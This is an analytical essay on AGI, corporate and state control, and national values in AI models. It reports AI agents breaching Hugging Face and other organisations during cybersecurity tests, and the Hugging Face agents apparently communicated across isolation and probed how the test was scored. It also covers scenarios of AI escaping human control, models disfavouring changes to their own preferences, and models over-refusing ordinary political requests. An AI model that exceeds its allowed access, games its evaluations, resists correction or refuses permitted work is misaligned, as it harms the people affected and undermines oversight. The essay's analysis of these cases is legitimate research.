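On paper, if a government lawfully compelled Anthropic to change Claude, the company could retrain it, and Claude wouldn't be supposed to fight back. A government that copied the weights itself might have more trouble, because Anthropic wants Claude to withdraw its help if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights or bypassed the company's official procedures. A lawful seizure isn't theft, but a model could easily mistake it for theft, and the government might then have to retrain it without the people who know how.

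The constitution describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, which doesn't prove that Claude will behave that way. It covers Anthropic's general models and allows for exceptions in specialised ones, so officials can't assume it describes Claude Gov. The D.C. Circuit majority stressed that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority treated those restrictions as a way for the company to control its customers. For Anthropic, they are also a way to limit what its future leaders can do.

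A model can also go beyond its instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills and hadn't told them to attack the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had found a way to communicate. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

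The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. If a government had ordered OpenAI to stop the attack on 12 July, the company might sincerely have denied involvement. Once OpenAI knew, it moved to contain the agents, so it hadn't permanently lost control of them.

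Anthropic had a similar problem to OpenAI's. Later in July, it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). These incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, where models had the tools and a reason to attack something. They are stronger evidence that developers can fail to notice what their agents are doing than that AI used for ordinary office work is about to escape.

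They also make punishment harder to apply fairly. If a model refuses an order or does something forbidden, officials may not know whether the developer planned it, was careless or did its best to prevent it. Punishing every failure would encourage developers to be careful, but it might also encourage them to hide incidents. If officials treat every failure as an accident, developers can disobey deliberately and escape punishment.

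### Could AGI put a company beyond the state?

As Forethought points out, a government begins with far more physical power than a company that owns an AGI. The boldest claim about AGI is that the company could ignore its government anyway. To do so, it would need a lead that grew faster than officials could respond, that it could hide until intervention was too late, and that was large enough to overcome the state's police and armed forces.

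There is some evidence for rapid progress. AI models already help developers write the software used to build the next models, and jhallard cites reports that employees of the AI company xAI relied on Claude for programming until Anthropic cut off their access. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 wrote an operating system, which suggests that such models can also manage much larger projects. If models could take over most AI research, a small lead might grow quickly.

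But jhallard describes the current feedback as well short of an intelligence explosion, and developers still rely on scarce researchers and slow chip deliveries. A company would also need to turn better software into power over people with guns, and robots and weapons take time to manufacture. Cyberattacks could be faster, but officials can disconnect some systems and keep giving orders in person.

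A developer can keep a new model secret from the government for a short time. Anthropic had Mythos before it briefed officials, and no federal law automatically required it to tell them. A developer could use such a model internally for months while selling the public a weaker one.

Keeping a much larger project secret would be harder. News organisations reported on Anthropic's private negotiations with the Pentagon while they were under way, and one published Amodei's angry internal memo within a week. Researchers often change employers, and a company that borrows tens of billions of dollars for data centres has to tell its lenders something about its plans. Automation could reduce the number of people able to leak, but it wouldn't hide the project's electricity use.

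The evidence for a large lead is weakest, because different tests still put different developers ahead. A few points on an index are also weak evidence of whether a company could defeat an army. Forethought suggests that a decisive lead might allow a developer to automate more than 99% of the economy, for example, or disarm every other military power without bloodshed. By contrast, Fable 5.2 scored only about half marks on a test of ordinary business workflows.

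One company would struggle to meet all three conditions at once. A larger lead would probably require more compute, which would involve more suppliers and make the project easier to notice. Very fast progress could reduce the need for secrecy, but only if the company didn't have to wait for new chips or factories. The company would also need its employees and its model to cooperate. Claude would refuse to help Anthropic seize power if its training worked as intended.

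A company could gain much influence without meeting any of these conditions. It could obey every court order while officials became steadily less willing to issue orders it disliked. This is more plausible than open defiance because it requires only a useful product and a government that has grown used to it.

Automation could eventually reverse part of this change, since a few executives would be easier to pressure than hundreds of researchers who could resign. But officials would have fewer independent experts to tell them whether the AGI was following the executives' orders, or whether the executives understood what it was doing.

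## Would the first country with AGI be able to set the world order?

A country with AGI could shape the world order in three ways: through overwhelming power, through the values built into widely used systems, and through the dependence of allies and customers. Values and dependence could matter even if several countries had AGI. To gain overwhelming power, one country or coalition would have to stay far ahead of everyone else long enough to turn its lead into weapons, factories and rules that other governments obey. Current leads look too short for that, but a lead could last long enough if AI systems took over AI research in the leading country and its rivals could not soon do the same.

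### The case for a decisive lead

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that the first country with AGI could set the world order through overwhelming power. His argument starts with an intelligence explosion. According to the unofficial *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected this to produce superintelligence about a year after AGI.

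At that speed, AI systems could go from matching human experts to greatly exceeding them in a few months. The leading country then uses its systems to develop weapons and robotics. Aschenbrenner imagines a century of military progress in less than ten years, and an economy that might grow by tens of percent a year. He thinks that within a decade at most, the leader's economy would be far larger than those of its rivals, and its factories could produce billions of drones.

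Finally, the leader uses its dominance to set rules. Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China and other adversaries a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. They would accept safety norms and limits on the spread of superintelligence, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs. He expects them to agree because they would know that they had lost.

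Amodei proposed a similar "entente" strategy for a coalition of democracies in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The coalition would secure its own supply of chips, keep them from adversaries and use its lead to gain military superiority. It would then offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support. Amodei thought even a temporary lead might be enough. He sounded more worried in the essay's January 2026 sequel. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying it is "deeply unclear" whether our political and social systems are mature enough for the power they are about to receive.

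In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the strategy "fundamentally flawed". He thinks it would harm the United States, mainly because he expects the race to produce a system that nobody can control. If he is right, the winner of the race would not set any rules.

### How long do leads last?

*Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026), an essay in AI Frontiers, describes a winner-takes-all view that many American leaders hold without spelling it out. On this view, if the United States masters AI first, it will gain power over China and American values will spread by themselves. Drexel accepts that history offers some support for this, since Britain's industrial revolution helped to spread British law and language as well as British goods.

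But he doubts that either country will hold a big enough lead for long enough to extend its values worldwide unchallenged. Chinese developers tend to trail American ones by "just months" and spend far less. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has estimated a lag of about four months for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Such estimates compare released models, so a company that keeps its best model private, as Anthropic did for a time with Mythos, may be further ahead than the estimates indicate.

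Drexel's main precedent is the atomic bomb. Many of the people who built it expected a lasting American advantage, but the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Spies had helped, and the first Soviet device closely followed an American design. An AGI could be easier to steal and use than a bomb design, because model weights are a computer file and running them doesn't require enriched uranium.

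Aschenbrenner agrees about theft. In 2024 he thought that China could easily infiltrate American developers, and he wanted the government to tighten their security. He believed that somebody could explain the most valuable algorithmic ideas in a one-hour call. This need not conflict with jhallard's point that developers have no written recipe, because jhallard was describing a seizure that drives the researchers away. Chinese developers already have teams experienced in training large models, so a stolen idea would be much more useful to them than to a government that had lost the researchers.

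CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, advises the United States to prepare to "reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first". If that plan is sensible for the United States, we can expect China to have a similar one for copying American AGI.

A country that stole an AGI's weights would still need chips to run it. With a tenth of the computing power, it could run roughly a tenth as many copies, so export controls on chips might let the United States keep more AI workers even after it no longer had better ones. Aschenbrenner doubted that chips would hold China back for long. He estimated in 2024 that a chip from Nvidia, the main American designer, gave only two to three times as much performance for the money as an equivalent Chinese AI chip. He also pointed out that in a decade China had built roughly as much new electricity capacity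 as the United States has in total.

### What an intelligence explosion would change

People who expect an intelligence explosion can accept everything Drexel says about recent years. They reply that people still did most of the research during the period of these short lags, and that the same lag would matter much more once AI did the research.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study (Sytsma 2026), cites estimates that better software currently has the same effect as doubling a developer's computing power about every six months. Automating AI research might cut that to one or two months. At today's pace, a four-month lead is equivalent to having about 1.6 times as much computing power. It would be equivalent to four times as much if the doubling took two months, and 16 times as much if it took one.

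Even so, the follower would be only four months behind. If it also automated its research, it would make the same rapid progress four months later, and the capability gap would shrink again when the leader began to run out of improvements. The leader would have to do something irreversible in those four months, or keep the follower from automating its research at all.

Sytsma's own model looks at a slower process. It has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Better AI leads to wider use, and wider use produces experience that improves the AI. Meanwhile, the follower imitates the leader, which tends to close the gaps. When hardware is plentiful, the lead keeps growing if

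*b* × *r* > *f* × *g*

Here *b* is how strongly wider use improves the technology, and *r* is how strongly better technology widens its use. The technology gap would close on its own at rate *f*, and the usage gap at rate *g*.

Suppose each gap would close at 20% a year, which makes the right-hand side 0.04. If *b* and *r* are both 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the lead fades. If they are both 0.3, it is 0.09 and the lead compounds. A country could therefore extend its lead over its rivals without an intelligence explosion if it learned from using AI faster than they could copy it. In an intelligence explosion, the technology gap widens by itself, which makes *f* negative, so the lead grows even if *b* and *r* are tiny.

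Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values. The follower was on course to catch up in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96% of those runs included an intelligence explosion.

Sytsma drew the values evenly from wide ranges, not according to how likely they are, so this result does not mean that such dominance has a 50% chance. More than 60% of the range for the technology gap assumes an explosion, and only about one in twenty of the runs without one reached the hundredfold gap. He also set the top of the technology-gap range by assuming that only the leader automates its research, which Drexel's side would dispute. The simulations are good evidence that an explosion confined to one country would matter enormously, but they provide no evidence that such an explosion will happen.

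In the runs with an explosion, the hundredfold gap took about ten years to appear on average, which suggests that economic dominance would take a while. Sytsma also tested a policy in which the follower began to restrict the leader's access to chips and ability to expand once the leader was five times richer. The strongest version prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an explosion, but in only 12% of those with one. A rival that believed an explosion was coming would therefore have a reason to act early.

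For now, Drexel has the stronger argument, because people have measured the short lags, while an explosion in one country alone is still a hypothesis. His case would weaken quickly if one country's developers automated most of their research and the other's could not.

### From better models to greater power

AGI adds to a country's power only when people use it. CNAS argues that possessing it "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because the system would have to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. Smartphones, which Sytsma uses as one guide to the speed of adoption, took about four years to go from 10% to 50% of users. AGI might spread faster, since it could largely install itself, but an army would still want to test it before trusting it with weapons.

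Hardware is slower. Sytsma cites estimates that a chip factory takes between two and a half and six and a half years to build, and a data centre between 15 months and five and a half years. A four-month lead would end before the leader finished either. AGI could improve the designs and the planning, but builders would still have to pour concrete and wait for machines to arrive.

These delays don't always help the follower. In Sytsma's model, a richer leader can spend more on scarce hardware, run more AI on it and use the income to buy more hardware. The shortage slows both countries and makes it harder for the poorer one to catch up.

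Aschenbrenner's main example of military dominance is the 1991 Gulf War, when a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and he thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

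The comparison depends heavily on the length of the lead. A century of progress in ten years is ten times the normal speed, so a two-year lead would put a country 20 years ahead, about as far as the coalition was. A four-month lead would put it a little over three years ahead. To gain 20 years in four months, military research would have to run at 60 times its normal speed. These figures cover only the design of weapons, while the coalition had already built its weapons and spent years training people to use them. The political scientist Stephen Biddle also argues that technology was so effective in 1991 partly because the Iraqis made serious mistakes, such as failing to prepare their positions properly.

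Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down older militaries by hacking them, which would avoid the need for factories to build new tanks or aircraft. This is the most plausible way for a short lead to become decisive, because an attacker can copy software at almost no cost. The attacker would still need to know that it had disabled nearly everything that mattered, including nuclear weapons on networks it might not be able to reach, because one surviving submarine could make the attack a disaster.

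### RAND's eight futures

The number of countries close to AGI could matter as much as which one gets there first. In another RAND study, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe eight futures that differ in who gains from AGI and whether one actor leads or several are in a close race. They tested their ideas in 26 interviews with AI researchers and foreign policy thinkers.

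| Result | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries gain | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

"The New '90s" comes closest to what Aschenbrenner wants. American companies build AGI in close partnership with the government. The technology is better at finding flaws in software than at fixing them, which favours attackers, so Washington takes direct control and limits who can use it. Other countries are more than a year behind in building AGI and several years behind in using it. The United States decides who gets access and who shares in the benefits, much as it dominated world politics after the Soviet Union collapsed.

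In the "Cold War 2" scenario, the United States and China try to deny each other the means to build AGI, but both end up with roughly equivalent systems. America loses its clear economic and military edge. Each side tries to lock other countries into its own technology, and autonomous weapons make an accidental clash more likely. Pavel and colleagues count this as a gain for America's adversaries because China has caught up, even though nobody has defeated the United States.

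An American company could be the first to build AGI in either of these futures, but they differ in how soon China follows. Chinese developers are only months behind, so late 2026 looks more like one of the close races than like "The New '90s".

A close race could still favour the United States. In the coalition future, developers in America, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI, but the United States and its allies restrict their adversaries' access to chips and adopt the technology faster, so the gap between the two sides then widens. This requires the allies to cooperate, because the United States doesn't control the whole chip supply chain.

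A large lead doesn't guarantee a good result for the leader either. In "The AGI Coup", a few companies deploy systems that escape human control, and governments lose power to them. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China sees America pulling ahead and takes military action before the lead becomes permanent. "The New '90s" also depends on Washington being able to direct American developers, and in 2026 the government failed to get one of them to drop two contract terms.

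Pavel and colleagues chose these futures because their effects would be large, but don't claim that any is likely. They also say it is unclear whether leading in AI would bring any geopolitical advantage, as the winner-takes-all view assumes, because a country that followed quickly might get most of the same benefits.

### Force and consent

Even if one country gained an overwhelming lead, it would have to turn its power into an order that other countries kept to. Aschenbrenner cites nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent. The United States, backed by its military power, offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up the bomb.

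The timing of those events weakens his argument. While the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union rejected its plan for international control of atomic energy, tightened its grip on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed in 1968, the Soviet Union had a large nuclear arsenal and had helped write the text. The two rivals agreed because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Drexel concludes that clever nuclear diplomacy contributed more to America's victory in the Cold War than nuclear superiority.

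Someone who expects superintelligence could reply that the early American nuclear monopoly was weak. The United States had few bombs in the 1940s and little desire for another war, but a superintelligent system might give its owner better weapons of every kind and ways to use them without mass slaughter. The objection is fair, and the nuclear precedent can't rule out more complete dominance.

But defeating an army is easier than governing the people it defended. The Gulf War left Saddam Hussein in power for another 12 years. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, it took Baghdad within weeks and then fought an insurgency for years. An occupier needs local officials, police officers and judges to cooperate, and many Iraqis refused.

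AGI might reduce that need. Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator could use robot police and constant surveillance to crush any resistance. A democracy could in principle use the same tools to crush resistance abroad, but it would then have an empire rather than the order built on self-restraint that Ikenberry describes.

Aschenbrenner proposes a much milder deal. If the United States kept its promise not to interfere, the Chinese Communist Party would still govern China, and the new rules would mostly concern superintelligence and the weapons it could produce. America would have secured its own safety and a veto over one technology, which falls far short of spreading its values around the world.

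China would also have to believe the promise. Its leaders would know before signing that a future American president who could defeat China with little harm to the United States might break it.

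## Do AI systems carry the values of the country that built them?

AI models carry some of the politics of the country that built them, but much less consistently than the winner-takes-all view requires. Chinese models often avoid subjects that Beijing censors, or give softened answers about them. But they answer questions of personal morality much like American models do, and American models' answers don't reliably favor the United States.

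This section examines whether an American AGI would spread American or liberal values simply because people used it. Someone in Jakarta or Nairobi might ask it about elections, history or how to raise a child, and over the years millions of its answers could change what people there consider normal. For this to happen, American models would need to have distinctive values, express them in other languages, and keep them after foreign companies had adapted the models. American and liberal values can also conflict, since a model whose values include human rights may well criticise an American president.

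### How values get into a model

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the web. The model learns facts this way, and also which opinions tend to accompany which subjects. If newspapers in one language nearly always praise a government, the model will tend to do the same in that language.

A state that controls its newspapers can influence foreign models without contacting their developers. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found Chinese state media in an open collection of training text. They also gave further training to Llama 2, a model from the American company Meta that had seen almost no such material. After 6,400 state-scripted news examples, the retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time, according to Osmonbekov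 (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*. After 64,000, it described China as democratic, while the original called it an autocracy. This further training was concentrated on state media, which is only one part of a commercial model's training data.

Developers then turn the text predictor into an assistant in a stage called post-training. They show it examples of good answers, collect ratings of its replies, and adjust it to produce more of what the raters liked. Some also train it on written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Staff have to decide what counts as a fair or harmful answer, so their own views can enter the model without anyone planning it.

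To separate the two stages, Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven small open-weight models before and after post-training. They wrote 79 scenarios in which two countries clash, for example when one shoots down the other's military aircraft, and asked the models which country was more justified. They swapped the countries' roles and order so that a model that always blamed the first country named wouldn't look biased against a particular country. Their main results use the 31 scenarios that produced coherent answers.

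Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral about China. Afterwards, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. It even preferred an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, "Zhaodong", to one called "Bretherland", so it wasn't just repeating facts about real countries. All three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. But a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight, and only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China.

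These findings are compatible with those of Waight and colleagues, because a model may learn every side's account of a dispute from its training text, and post-training may then make one account the default. Bladon and Bent accept that their multiple-choice test could have missed leanings the models already had. They also can't tell whether developers intended the changes or caused them by accident while pursuing other goals, such as making the model more helpful.

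Chinese law also requires domestic models to embed socialist values, as Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*. Companies must register AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launching them to the public, and they had registered 611 generative AI services by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. A Chinese developer therefore has to anticipate what officials might reject.

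Finally, whoever deploys a model can change its behaviour. A company can give it standing instructions or put a filter between it and the user, and a company that has the weights can train it further. If a chatbot won't discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, the cause may be the app and not the model.

### How models describe political figures

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) is one of the broadest comparisons. The researchers had 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East describe 3,991 political figures, without asking for an opinion, in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. In a separate conversation, each model then rated how favourable its own description was on a five-point scale. Requesting descriptions is closer to ordinary use than giving a political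 questionnaire, where small changes in wording can produce different answers.

Buyl and colleagues found that American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favorably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did, while the Chinese models were more favorable to Chinese, Russian, Soviet and North Korean leaders. This comparison combines the effects of developer and language, but the researchers also found differences when they examined each separately. Western models tended to be more positive about people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, which is good evidence that they lean liberal.

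But American models differed too. Google's Gemini was more favourable to people with progressive causes, while Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was more favourable to advocates of national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. The values an American AGI spread might therefore depend on which company built it. Among Chinese models, Baidu's was closer to China and Russia, while Alibaba's was closer to the United States and Europe, perhaps because Alibaba wanted to compete abroad.

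Buyl and colleagues didn't try to identify the causes of these differences. Their method also can't show how a model would act, because a model that describes a dissident warmly might still help a government find him.

### Official Chinese narratives

The clearest national differences concern subjects that the Chinese government censors. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025).

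The absolute numbers were less dramatic. DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the result as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The US government had an interest in that result, which doesn't make the numbers wrong, but the test covered only Beijing's narratives, so it doesn't show whether American models repeat Washington's.

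Pan and Xu found a similar pattern in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, which put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models. According to CEIAS, the Chinese models refused to answer 30–60% of the time and the Western models at most 3%. The gap was smaller on less sensitive questions, which suggests that censorship, and not just weaker technology, caused it. Pan and Xu wrote their questions in June 2023, so newer models may behave differently.

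DeepSeek's models became more evasive over time. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports that DeepSeek V3 gave complete answers to 52% of sensitive questions in Chinese, but the first version of R1 did so for only 30%. A later version of R1 often gave stock replies that read like party statements. Since these models share a base model, the change supports Bladon and Bent's view that post-training matters a great deal.

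### The language of the question

Even a Chinese model may convey little of Beijing's politics to people who don't write in Chinese. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

American models change with the language too. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested models that interpret images and text. Every model, whatever its origin, framed its answers in line with the Chinese state more often when the prompt was in Chinese. The models refused slightly less often in Chinese than in English, so they were mostly changing their answers rather than withholding them.

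| Source and model | What the researchers counted | Chinese prompts | English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechRepublic, on DeepSeek V3.1 | Answers matching misleading party talking points | 12% | 5% |
| NIST, on Kimi K2 Thinking | Party talking points the model agreed with | About 26% | 7% |
| *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, on all models | Answers with state-aligned framing | 16% | 6% |

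The tests used different questions and definitions, so results are comparable between the two languages within a row, but not between rows.

Waight and colleagues found the same effect in older commercial models. When they asked identical political questions in both languages, the Chinese-language answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 88.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus, Osmonbekov reports. Across 37 countries, they also found that models tended to give more favourable answers about governments with little press freedom when users wrote in the country's main language instead of English. This second result is a correlation, so something other than state media could explain part of it.

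The effect isn't universal. In Bladon and Bent's tests, five of the seven post-trained models became more favourable to China when prompted in Chinese, but Qwen became less so, and the overall pattern could easily have been chance. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues using several kinds of prompt. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, the model kept the same stance across all prompts. In the rest, it changed at least once, and some models took opposite sides in different languages.

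This counts against the idea that American values would spread automatically. An American AGI might present a liberal view of Chinese politics to English speakers but a view closer to the Communist Party's to Chinese speakers, whom American officials would presumably most like to persuade.

### American models that don't favour America

*Utility Engineering* found an American model that appeared to value American lives less than those of several other nationalities. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly made models choose between two outcomes and worked out how highly each model ranked them. To compare lives in different countries, they fitted a curve for each country:

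*U*(*N*) = *a* × ln *N* + *b*

Here *U* is the value the model seems to place on *N* lives in that country, *a* is how strongly *U* depends on *N*, and *b* raises or lowers the whole curve. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of the numbers of lives that give the same *U*. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. It also ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones.

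That is hardly American nationalism, and probably no one at OpenAI wanted it. But the ten-to-one ratio is less precise than it sounds. If two countries have the same *a*, a ratio of ten to one requires their *b* values to differ by 2.3 when *a* is 1, but by only 0.46 when *a* is 0.2. A model whose answers depend little on the number of lives can therefore seem extremely prejudiced because of a slight preference between countries. The models also had to answer "A" or "B", so they couldn't answer that all lives are equal, which GPT-4o may well do when asked directly.

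American models can be biased against China without being biased towards the United States. In Bladon and Bent's study, the American models (Meta's LLaMA 3 and Google's Gemma 4) generally favoured other countries over China. But this preference was weakest when the other country was the United States, and much stronger when it was Indonesia, Canada or Australia.

The models' domestic politics don't follow the US government's either. Mazeika and colleagues compared models' preferences on 150 American policy proposals with those of simulated politicians, and found that most models clustered on the left. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". His administration evidently didn't trust American models to share its values.

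American models sometimes apply authoritarian governments' speech laws to people in free countries. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech*, the Oversight Board (2026), an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, had researchers in Australia ask ten commercial models for politically critical material, such as protest flyers. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries that punish criticism of the authorities, compared with 14% of requests about five freer countries (Oversight Board, *An Export We Don't Want*).

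Claude Sonnet 4 produced all five flyers the researchers requested against Trump but refused all five against China's leader, Xi Jinping. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast didn't refuse any of the political requests, so developers can evidently avoid such refusals. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* reports that the board couldn't determine the cause. Post-training may have made some models cautious about anything illegal, and they may then have applied Chinese or Thai law to a user in Australia.

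### Chinese models with American morals

Chinese models' answers to questions about personal morality look surprisingly American. Haslett and colleagues gave ten Chinese and ten American models two surveys that thousands of people in both countries had already answered. One is about moral principles such as loyalty, equality and respect for authority, and the other is about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can ever be justified.

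All the models answered both surveys more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the first survey, a model's country of origin made no detectable difference to this gap. On the second, the gap was about 10% smaller among Chinese models. Asking the questions in Chinese or telling the model that it was Chinese changed the answers only slightly.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' preferences become more alike as the models become more capable. They suspect this happens because developers train the models on much of the same text. If so, American ideas about private life could spread through Chinese models too, and it would matter less whether the first AGI was American.

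This finding of similarity doesn't cover politics. Haslett and colleagues left out survey questions about political systems because there were no Chinese responses to compare, so they didn't test the subjects where Chinese censorship is strongest. Some models also refused to answer questions about topics such as abortion, which removed five of the twenty from the main comparison on the second survey. A Chinese AGI could plausibly share many Americans' views on divorce and still refuse to discuss Tiananmen Square.

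### From opinions to conduct

These experiments mostly measure what models write in response to short prompts. None tracked whether users' values changed, and none gave a model a long task in which it could subtly favour one country. Researchers might learn more by having a model negotiate for an Indonesian company, first with an American supplier and then with a Chinese one, and comparing the deals. Some researchers have run simulated nuclear crises, which come closer to testing conduct, though the model has only the information the simulation provides.

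An AGI would do much more than answer questions, so its limits and instructions could matter more than its opinions. Suppose a foreign interior ministry asks an American AGI to search phone records for the organisers of a protest. If the AGI has been trained not to help suppress dissent, it may refuse. Without that limit, it could find the organisers even if it would describe them as brave defenders of democracy. The developer might also sell the ministry a version with fewer limits, as Anthropic already offers different safeguards to different customers.

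Instructions can weaken a leaning without removing it. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to be as neutral as possible, its odds of judging China's actions more justified fell from about 22:1 to about 4:1. An owner who wanted an even-handed AGI would therefore have to do more than instruct it to be neutral. Even a subtle leaning could matter if the system made millions of unchecked decisions, such as which news stories to show or which loan applications to reject.

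Retraining can change a model much more. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change reduced its political bias and carried over to new situations. They also found that larger models were less favourable to future changes to their preferences. This was another stated preference, so it doesn't show that a model would resist retraining, but it is a reason to test for resistance as models become more capable.

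A foreign government that rents access to an American AGI has to work within the developer's limits. If it had the weights and enough expertise, it could try to replace those limits with its own, much as Waight and colleagues altered an American model so that it called China a democracy.

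## Would an American owner use AGI to support a Western-aligned order?

An American owner would probably use AGI to support a Western-aligned order while it still needed its allies' factories, markets and consent. The owner's behavior after that is much harder to predict. Courts and voters can restrain an American government, but voters can also elect one that dislikes the order. A company that owned an AGI would answer first to its customers and investors, who may not care about alliances.

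### The case for an American AGI

The United States currently depends on its partners to build advanced AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC makes most of those chips in Taiwan, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that goes with them. A president who drove these partners away could lose the hardware needed to build the next model. An American owner therefore has practical reasons to maintain the Western order, whatever its leaders think of liberal values.

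American institutions can also restrain whoever is in charge. Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic showed that a court could stop an administration from punishing a company, and a president who used an AGI to threaten an ally would face leaks, lawsuits and elections. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, drew several replies making similar points. One commenter argued that the world would be more likely to hear about reckless decisions or early accidents in the United States than in China, because the Chinese government controls the media.

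Exports could then give partners a stake in American success. A country whose hospitals and ministries run on American models has a reason to stay on good terms with Washington, and the supplier has an incentive to treat its customers well so that they don't leave. William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, wants the next generation of global AI infrastructure to be "built on American technology, standards, and values", according to his agency, the International Trade Administration.

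Supporters also compare American leadership with Chinese leadership, the alternative they expect. Sam Altman contrasts America and its allies spreading AI's benefits with authoritarian governments using AI to "cement and expand their power". Arjun Panickssery quotes him in *China Derangement Syndrome*, an essay that criticises the fear of Chinese leadership.

The comparison matters less if both countries will get AGI anyway. Another reply in the LessWrong discussion says the choice is usually between China getting AGI 6–12 months after the United States and getting it 3–6 months after, and rarely between AGI in America and AGI in China. If so, an American lead would allow some time to set rules before the United States had to live with a Chinese AGI.

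### Exporting American AI

The US government already has a programme that uses American AI to increase American influence. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, directing the Commerce Department to promote complete packages of American AI abroad. Companies had to form groups that could supply chips and servers, data systems, models, security, and applications for uses such as health care. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* explains that foreign companies could join unless they were based in China or under Chinese control. Officials presume that a package meets the American-content requirement if at least 51% of the value of its hardware comes from the United States.

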